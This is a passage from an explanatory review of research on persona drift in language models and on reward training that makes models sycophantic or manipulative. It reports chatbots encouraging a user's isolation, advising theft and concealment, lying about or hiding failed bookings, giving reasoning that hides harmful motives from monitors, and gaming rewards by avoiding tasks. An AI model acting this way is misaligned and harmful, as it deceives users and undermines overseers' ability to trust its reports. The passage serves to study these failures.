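The most troubling conversation with Qwen involved a simulated user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always listen. It encouraged the user's talk of going off-grid, and when they said they would never speak to anyone else, it promised to be with them forever. It also missed a possible reference to suicide. During the chat, its activations moved steadily away from the assistant persona. Similar drift might explain the strange long chats of Microsoft's Bing, but outsiders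 can't check because they have no access to that model's activations.

Leaving the assistant character makes bad behaviour possible, and whether it happens depends on which character replaces it. In another test, the further a model's first reply was from the assistant character, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon was much more dangerous.

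### Keeping a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping, which sets a minimum value τ for how far the activations point towards the assistant. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, then whenever the projection a · v falls below τ:

new activation = a + (τ − a · v) × v

If the minimum is 5 and the projection is 2, capping adds 3 units of the assistant direction. If the projection is above 5, capping changes nothing, so it is gentler than steering every reply. The researchers applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

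Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get round safety training. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. But without capping, these prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so many would still work. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same kinds of test, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

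There is much less evidence on ordinary drift. When the researchers replayed the isolated user's messages with capping on, Qwen was still supportive but suggested contact with other people. This was a single conversation with the user's messages fixed in advance. A real person might have responded differently to the better replies, so the replay can't show how that person would have fared.

### Long conversations that return to the default

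Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found the opposite movement. They used system prompts to make three models either sarcastic or cold, then ran each through 100 conversations of 100 turns. An AI judge scored every reply on 7-point scales for qualities such as harm, empathy and seeming human. The table shows how far, on average, these scores were from those of the same model without a persona at the same point in the conversation.

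| Model | Sarcastic, early → late | Cold, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

The sarcastic persona faded sharply in two of the models but hardly at all in Gemini. The cold persona became warmer in all three. Both personas faded faster in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

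Post-training may have made the default character stable, so that models return to it, but there are more mundane explanations. The software kept only a sliding window of each long conversation, so early examples of the persona's style would have dropped out of the context. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes such fading to models attending less to the system prompt as a conversation grows. The users were also scripts that repeatedly asked for advice, the kind of request that brought Qwen back from its role as a broker.

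The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Reani and colleagues compare each persona with the model's normal replies in the same conversation, and those replies may have drifted too. If the normal replies become too intimate in a long chat about mental health, a cold persona that grows warmer is moving towards them and perhaps away from the assistant as Lu and colleagues measure it. Taking both measurements on the same conversations would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

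A model that returns to its default character may still adopt a harmful persona when told to. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues instructed models to be psychologically harmful and sent each one the same message about mental health 100 times. Gemini played the harmful persona in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the instruction every time. All requests to DeepSeek failed with blocks or errors.

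### Does "character" explain the change?

Explaining a model's malicious answers by its malicious character could be circular if the answers are the only evidence of that character. The internal measurements make the explanation less circular, because the idea of a character led to two predictions that could have failed. The toxic persona feature rose before any misaligned answers appeared, and a vector from a story about Alex changed what an assistant did.

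*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that persona vectors are "gateway features", which affect a model's behaviour in almost every context. This can explain why training on a narrow task also changes behaviour elsewhere. A model trained to write code with security holes could learn a rule that applies only to code, but strengthening a malicious character it already has would fit the training examples with a smaller change. The model then behaves maliciously in conversations about marriage and money too. The theory predicts that steering should stop working in late layers, because earlier layers have already determined what the model will do. Vetter and colleagues found effective features only in middle layers, which fits this prediction, but they tested only a few layers in each model.

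Still, "character" is a loose term for these findings. Wang and colleagues' misaligned models did different kinds of harm, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern. In Gemma 2, one feature produced speeches about being worshipped and another produced rigid rules about gender. Several directions seem to be involved, and people or AI models chose the directions' names after reading examples.

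A feature may also respond to the subject of a text rather than to the model's own disposition. Gupta and colleagues warn that deception detectors can go off on honest text that involves villains or high stakes. Similarly, a high reading for evil could mean that a user is discussing a crime novel. Developers should therefore treat persona readings as a reason to look at a conversation, not as proof that the model's character has changed for the worse. The findings of these studies don't depend on the model having intentions or feelings, nor do they show that it has them.

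The results may not hold for current large models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini are now old, and most of the other models here have 70 billion weights or fewer. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Larger size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than GPT-4o, and follow-up work reviewed by Betley and colleagues found higher rates of misalignment in larger models in two of three model families. Newer post-training methods might solve it. Outsiders can repeat the insecure-code experiment on any closed model that its owner lets customers fine-tune, but only the owner can measure that model's position on an Assistant Axis.

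## Experiments that train models on simulated users and audiences

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini became misaligned when it was trained with a grader designed to favour wrong answers. User approval is a less obvious cause of problems, because people who press thumbs-up usually think they got a good answer. To test directly whether training on approval can make a model manipulative, researchers would have to release a model to vulnerable people, train it on their reactions and release it again. Williams and colleagues thought this would be very costly and might be unethical, so they simulated the users with other language models.

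### The training loop

The researchers started from Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and trained it further in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another copy of Llama 3 8B predicted how each user would rate the replies on a scale from 1 to 10. They counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They didn't ask models for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly because models were bad at giving these as sparingly as people do.

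Training then made the model more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-down, and the updated model went into the next round. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits user feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a comparison between answers. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

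The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then tested the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never got the same one twice and couldn't memorise what to say.

### What the model learned

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. After training, the model supported such habits and plans, sometimes with practical advice. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who wondered about selling medication from work and replacing it after a win. The model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

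In the booking setting, the model learned to lie about failed bookings, cast doubt on trips, and act as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more details.

In a third setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as gamble online or neglect their medication. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful step. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

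In the political setting, the model inferred users' views from their questions and agreed with them. It often did this before training, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

Some of these results are better evidence of manipulation than others. The therapy users wanted encouragement and could see they were getting it, so that behaviour is closer to extreme sycophancy. The same is true of the political answers. Leaving out risks to get an undecided person to act is manipulation, and so is hiding a failed booking.

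Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, so the effect isn't limited to Llama. The researchers tuned the training less carefully for Gemma and expect that more tuning would have produced more harm. Still, all of these models are small compared with commercial chatbots.

In theory, training over more turns should favour slower kinds of influence, so the researchers also tried up to 10 turns. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not much more common than with one or two turns. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether chatbots would learn to manipulate people gradually.

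### When only 2% of users are gameable

Because many people who ask a therapist about their drinking would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement, Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. One group, the gameable users, had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave higher ratings to replies that supported their harmful plans. The other users, whose profiles suggested independence, preferred replies that advised against such plans.

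When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell. The reward formula predicts this kind of targeting when the prompt describes the user.

The researchers' selection method may help explain why so few gameable users were enough. As they describe it, the algorithm ranks all the conversations in a round together and keeps the top sixteenth, or about 6%, as positive examples. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of the conversations could make up nearly a third of the positive examples. Feedback buttons in real products could have a similar effect, since all the feedback comes from the few people who press them.

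A profile that describes someone as gullible is a strong hint, so the researchers tried weaker ones, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, they removed the profiles, but users' messages showed whether the user wanted help or permission. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the two groups' messages were hard to tell apart, the model had trouble distinguishing them after one message but did well after two. In another version, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because a description like "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. The model needed only a clue that predicted who would give high ratings, not a notion of vulnerability.

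Harm to non-gameable users was greatest in the version where both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users. A real chatbot will often be unable to tell which kind a new user is, so it may also harm users outside the group whose feedback caused the behaviour.

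Some users may also give bad feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could spread false information through a model's answers.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into every training round. The data came from public datasets of answers, labelled to show which ones people had judged safer or more helpful. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, probably because general safety examples rarely involve a dependent user asking for permission and so don't contradict what the model has learned about such users.

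They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Some versions of this filter used a short instruction to look for harm, and one used a long list of principles. Another scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and another turned the rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

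In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In one example, a user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned being nervous about the monkeys at the temples, and the flight search had failed. In its notes, the model didn't mention the failure and planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. This is arguably worse for the user than a false confirmation, because they would soon notice a missing ticket but might never learn why the chatbot had talked them out of the trip.

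The filter, GPT-4o-mini, let many of these conversations through, even though its input included the failed search and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, and the ones it missed were fairly mild. The model still became harmful, apparently by learning from borderline cases and going further in the same direction. A more accurate judge might solve the booking problem but not necessarily this one, because the judge was already fairly accurate here.

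### Passing the tests

The researchers then checked whether ordinary tests would detect these models. In one test of sycophancy, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes. In another, it gives feedback on a poem or an argument that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. They also used RealToxicityPrompts, which measures abusive language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user was gameable. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data made models look safer on the tests but hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations.

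Harmful behaviour consistently carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings. These results therefore weren't due to the model behaving badly only in situations it had trained on. The tests probably missed the problem because they don't include anyone like the users who can be gamed.

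A judge model can find the more blatant cases if it reads conversations like those used in training, but usually only the developer has those conversations. Akbulut and colleagues study the harm more directly by having real participants discuss policy, finance or health with a model, then measuring both its manipulative tactics and the changes in participants' beliefs and decisions.

### Reasons for bad advice

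Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy model, trained with 10% gameable users, to write out its reasoning before each reply, which it hadn't done in training. In one test, a restaurant owner called Pedro had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and told him to take it. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model talked about the dangers of relapse.

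In its reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. They tried to rule out such justifications with a profile stating that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one of those 19, it misread the profile and claimed that the user would die without the drug.

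The model sometimes wrote more sinister things, such as wanting control over a user's life. These statements are weak evidence that it had such a goal, because the prompt told it to keep asking why it wanted each thing until it reached the root of its motivation, which invites dramatic answers. But the kinder justifications are a practical problem whether or not they reflect how the model reached its advice, because anyone monitoring its stated motives would mostly have found concern for the user.

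### Do the simulated users prove too much?

The experiments can't show how often real people reward bad advice, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences into the instructions. In the overspending conversations, the instructions described a gameable user as someone who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the booking conversations, they described the user as someone who doesn't like errors.

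The booking chatbot didn't have to discover by itself that it could hide a failure, because its instructions said that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot told them. The instructions did, however, ask it to handle errors gracefully and not to invent ticket details.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. They add that if 2% of users are enough to produce it, the simulated ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority. They also point to a study by Wen and others in which feedback training made a model better at misleading real evaluators.

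The reply does answer one version of the objection, since feedback training wouldn't be safe just because most people prefer honest advice. But the researchers tested the 2% case only in the therapy setting, and their minority was unusually easy to learn from because gameable users followed a consistent rule and the simulation produced a rating for every reply. Real people seldom press a feedback button, and they press it for many different reasons. A user who wants permission to gamble one evening may be angry the next morning that the model gave it. We don't know whether training could pick out a 2% minority from feedback that noisy.

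The booking result depends less on finding such a minority, because even sensible users can't see a hidden error. But it depends on the company collecting ratings before the traveller discovers the error, which is likely if the rating button appears beside each reply.

### Competing for an audience

Sellers, politicians and influencers have an even stronger reason to train models on approval, because they compete for it. El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training in *Moloch's Bargain*, their term for competitive success that comes with worse behaviour. They had two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for electronic goods, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

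A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people each chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method taught the model to write messages like the one most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

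El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows how often the audience preferred the trained model (50% is a tie) and how often GPT-4o found a problem in its messages.

| Task and model | Training | Win rate (%) | Misleading or made-up claims, before → after (%) | Other problem, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
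| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 50.1 | 0.91 → 1.43 | – |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices and comments | 50.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 | – |
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 56.3 | 2.28 → 2.41 | – |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 | – |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 52.4 | 5.70 → 6.97 | Populism: 26.69 → 30.01 |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices and comments | 53.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 | Populism: 26.69 → 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | Choices | 54.2 | 5.08 → 6.41 | Populism: 23.02 → 24.45 |
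| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 | Populism: 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices | 55.4 | 1.66 → 3.97 | Unsafe encouragement: 1.60 → 1.69 |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 | Unsafe encouragement: 1.60 → 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | Choices | 52.8 | 7.78 → 6.64 | Unsafe encouragement: 0.98 → 1.24 |
| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 | Unsafe encouragement: 0.98 → 1.37 |

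Behaviour got worse after training in 18 of the 20 before-and-after comparisons. The exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, which won more often while containing fewer made-up figures. The best evidence of a trade-off between popularity and accuracy comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of made-up figures almost tripled as the posts became more popular.

The abstract gives a stronger impression than the results table because it combines figures from different rows. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the Llama model trained only on choices, whose deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. The 6.3% is also a lead in head-to-head choices, not an increase in the amount sold. The election gain comes from Llama and the election harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from the same model.

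Large percentage increases can also come from small counts. The 57% rise in misleading pitches from Qwen trained on choices was an increase from about 9 to about 15 pitches in 1,024, and that model hardly won more often than the original model. El and Zou averaged three rounds of GPT-4o's checks, which reduces noise from the checking but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

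The checks were narrow. For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source text. One post was clearly wrong because it raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from 78 to 80. But this check would miss a false claim without a number and flag a correct figure from another source. The sales check covered deceptive practices more generally, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

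When El and Zou replaced the film characters with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models again won more often. Populist language rose by 19.3% on average and misleading sales pitches by 18.0%. Made-up figures in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%, so some of the harms depended on who was in the audience.

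The objection to Williams and colleagues' simulated users applies less to El and Zou's audience, which was told only to choose in character, not to like falsehoods. But the audience saw only the competing messages and not the source, so it could not penalize invented details. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can look things up or return the product.

Real people also tested one trained model. They compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training on choices and comments, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The choices came from only 38 people and 49 products, so the evidence is less precise than it would be with 925 separate customers.

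GPT-4o found misleading claims in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, which would be about one of the 49 products, so this test doesn't show that dishonesty helps sell products. Most of the preference must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. A seller might be able to keep most of the gain while removing the false claims, which makes the result less bleak than the title suggests.

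### Training on real people's reactions

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a model that became more flattering after feedback training, but some companies have published controlled tests of training on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Meta that used Llama 3 70B. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave real users one of three versions of the model, and each version received at least a million prompts.

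| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained models sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often add a heart when a conversation ends well, so the model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations early. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. This is degenerate behaviour rather than manipulation, like the goblin metaphors, and it came from users' approval in a real product.

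Hearts from real users had some of the same flaws that Williams and colleagues built into their simulated ratings. The reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotionally dependent users are probably most common. An average over a million prompts wouldn't show whether a few of those users got worse advice.

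*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor trained a model on users' reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours. At one point, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Like the booking model that talked users out of their trips, it scored better by avoiding a task than by failing at it. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples that contained broken commands.

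Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases. The company argues that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed when real users are trying to get work done, so each one acts as a bug report. That is plausible for code, where users soon notice that nothing has changed. The argument is weaker for advice that pleases people at first but harms them months later.

Meta has also tested a task similar to El and Zou's sales task on a real audience. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past click rates to train a 7-billion-weight model that suggests ad text. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The study measured clicks and advertisers' use of the tool but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the training made the ads less accurate.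 Advertisers had to approve each text and may have caught some false claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from real people of a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At each turn, the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. On a 100-point scale of agreement, this made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but it added only about 0.6 points for commercial models. Across the study, methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models were told to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would start doing so on its own.

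Targeting also looks weaker in this study than in the therapy simulation. The researchers gave models participants' opinions and personal details through prompts, training examples or the reward model. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than 1 point. But this information was mostly political and demographic, and an average across thousands of people could miss a large effect on the few who depend on a chatbot for advice.

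## Studies of how real people rate and respond to models

Rewarding a model for approval makes it more sycophantic only if the people giving that approval tend to prefer agreement to correction. Williams and colleagues had to write that preference into their simulated users. Real people have it in some situations but not in others, and they sometimes approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong.

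### What annotators choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the others stay the same. It correctly predicted the workers' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion weights.

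No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, and the workers also favoured truthful answers. These two preferences conflict when the user is wrong, which may be why reward models score agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others.

The regression doesn't separate warranted agreement from harmful agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the two in HH-RLHF and two later datasets: Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. An AI judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

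| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 55% assumed in the muscle example falls between these figures, so the size of its reward gap was realistic. But the figures include many cases where the user was right, and in those cases the more agreeable answer was often the better one.

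The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. For unsound claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own questions. This support is loose because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

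People also preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model could use that cue to predict which users will reward agreement. High stakes had a less consistent effect, roughly doubling the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but reducing it from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

### Wrong answers that raters don't notice

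Raters may reward a false answer even when they have no wish to be agreed with. Sharma and colleagues tested this by having crowd workers judge answers to 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, the workers chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that argued convincingly for the misconception. They had no internet access, and the belief in question was someone else's.

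Raters usually chose the correction over the false answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, scoring the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Ordinary sycophantic answers would probably be preferred less often.

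*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and others, which Williams and colleagues cite, shows what can happen when a model trains on rewards with this weakness. The researchers used a standard form of reward training. For QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions, they based the reward on Chatbot Arena votes. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each model answer was correct.

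Training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and by 18.3% on APPS, a set of programming problems. Nobody had designed the training to produce misleading answers. Probing, a method that checks a model's activations for signs of deception, can detect models deliberately trained to mislead, but it didn't work here.

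A mistake that happens to sound convincing isn't manipulation, but it is more worrying when training makes mistakes harder to notice, because the ratings improve while the answers don't. Switching to independent raters wouldn't solve this, because these evaluators were already independent. More time or better tools for checking answers might help, since the time limit probably caused some of the errors.

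### Can a rater's mood bias the data?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a different source of bias. They suggest that prolonged stress may change which answers an annotator prefers. For example, the annotator may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, whether or not those answers endorse the user's beliefs.

In their model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns the average over all the states in the data. The effects of these states cancel out as the dataset grows if they are random and centred on the usual preference, but not if one state is common and always pushes the same way. Suppose rested annotators choose a soothing answer over a blunt one 50% of the time and strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If strained annotators supply 30%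 of the labels, the soothing answer wins 56% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the estimate of that 56% more precise.

Checking whether annotators agree with each other may not reveal the problem either, because people who work under the same conditions may shift together. But the proposal is so far only a hypothesis with a test plan. Most public evidence of strain comes from workers who label harmful content, not from people who compare ordinary answers. Public datasets rarely record workload or breaks, so the companies that employ annotators are best placed to run the test.

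### Flattering advice about quarrels

Annotators usually judge responses to somebody else's problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice that people might want for themselves.

The researchers first gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. People had already answered these requests, mostly in popular Reddit comments, with a few answers from professional advice columnists. For each model, the researchers considered only the answers that took a clear position and calculated the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

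The abstract says the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats this. The correct unit is percentage points, which the caption to The Decoder's chart uses in giving gaps of 38 to 55 points. The human rate was 39%, and the counts in an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), put the models at 77% to 94%, averaging about 87%. The gap on these questions is therefore about 48 points, and the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

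That comparison leaves out the answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. Across all answers, people explicitly endorsed the user's action about 12% of the time, and the models did so between 11% and 40% of the time. The two lowest models endorsed it about as often as people did. Popular Reddit comments may also be harsher than the advice a friend would give.

In a second test, the models were given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum that had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They sided with the writer 51% of the time on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The models had to pick one of two verdicts, so choosing at random would have given 50%. In a third test, which used statements about harmful or irresponsible acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a side.

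The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, then read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The table shows the effect of a flattering reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

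| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair things | Rated quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants who received flattering replies were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing in the three experiments to repair things by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. Those who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants also trusted the flattering model more, rating its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity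 6% to 9% higher in the first and third experiments.

This is the best evidence that people reward advice that makes them behave worse, but none of the participants got a balanced reply. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have liked the first version more partly because the second condemned them, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from blame. Cheng and colleagues explain that a middle condition is hard to design because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

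The live quarrels were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who saw less need to apologise may have been right. The harm is clearer in the imagined quarrels because other people had already judged them.

Part of the influence seems to be covert. In their written comments, participants called the flattering model objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one (7% and 8% of comments). In the experiment that varied the source, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement, so a "written by AI" label is unlikely to protect people from this kind of advice.

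### Users who notice and dislike flattery

Some users notice when a model flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written by 54,014 people in the second half of 2025. Many found the flattery irritating, especially replies that opened by praising the question. One user said they wanted to scream after every response.

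Users had also worked out ways to test for sycophancy. Someone running a start-up proposed deliberately bad business ideas to ChatGPT, which supported them all. Others pretended to be a different person, put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that the answer reversed when they reworded the question. The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 1.4% was about addiction to it.

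These percentages don't show how common such views are among users in general. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts probably over-represent people who had noticed a chatbot's flattery. They then estimated the shares by counting keywords. Some forum users wanted affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation.

The complaints are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results. People can easily spot gushing praise for a dull question, and the start-up owner already knew that the ideas were bad. Someone who has just had a row with their sister has no similarly easy way to recognise flattery in a reply that calmly takes their side. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery raised trust in a model's integrity less when the reply was warm and chatty, so people may be more suspicious of an effusive style.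 If users mark down only obvious flattery, training on their feedback could produce models that still take the user's side but no longer gush.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues studied ways of influencing people other than flattery, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side, while the others talked to Gemini for at least five turns.

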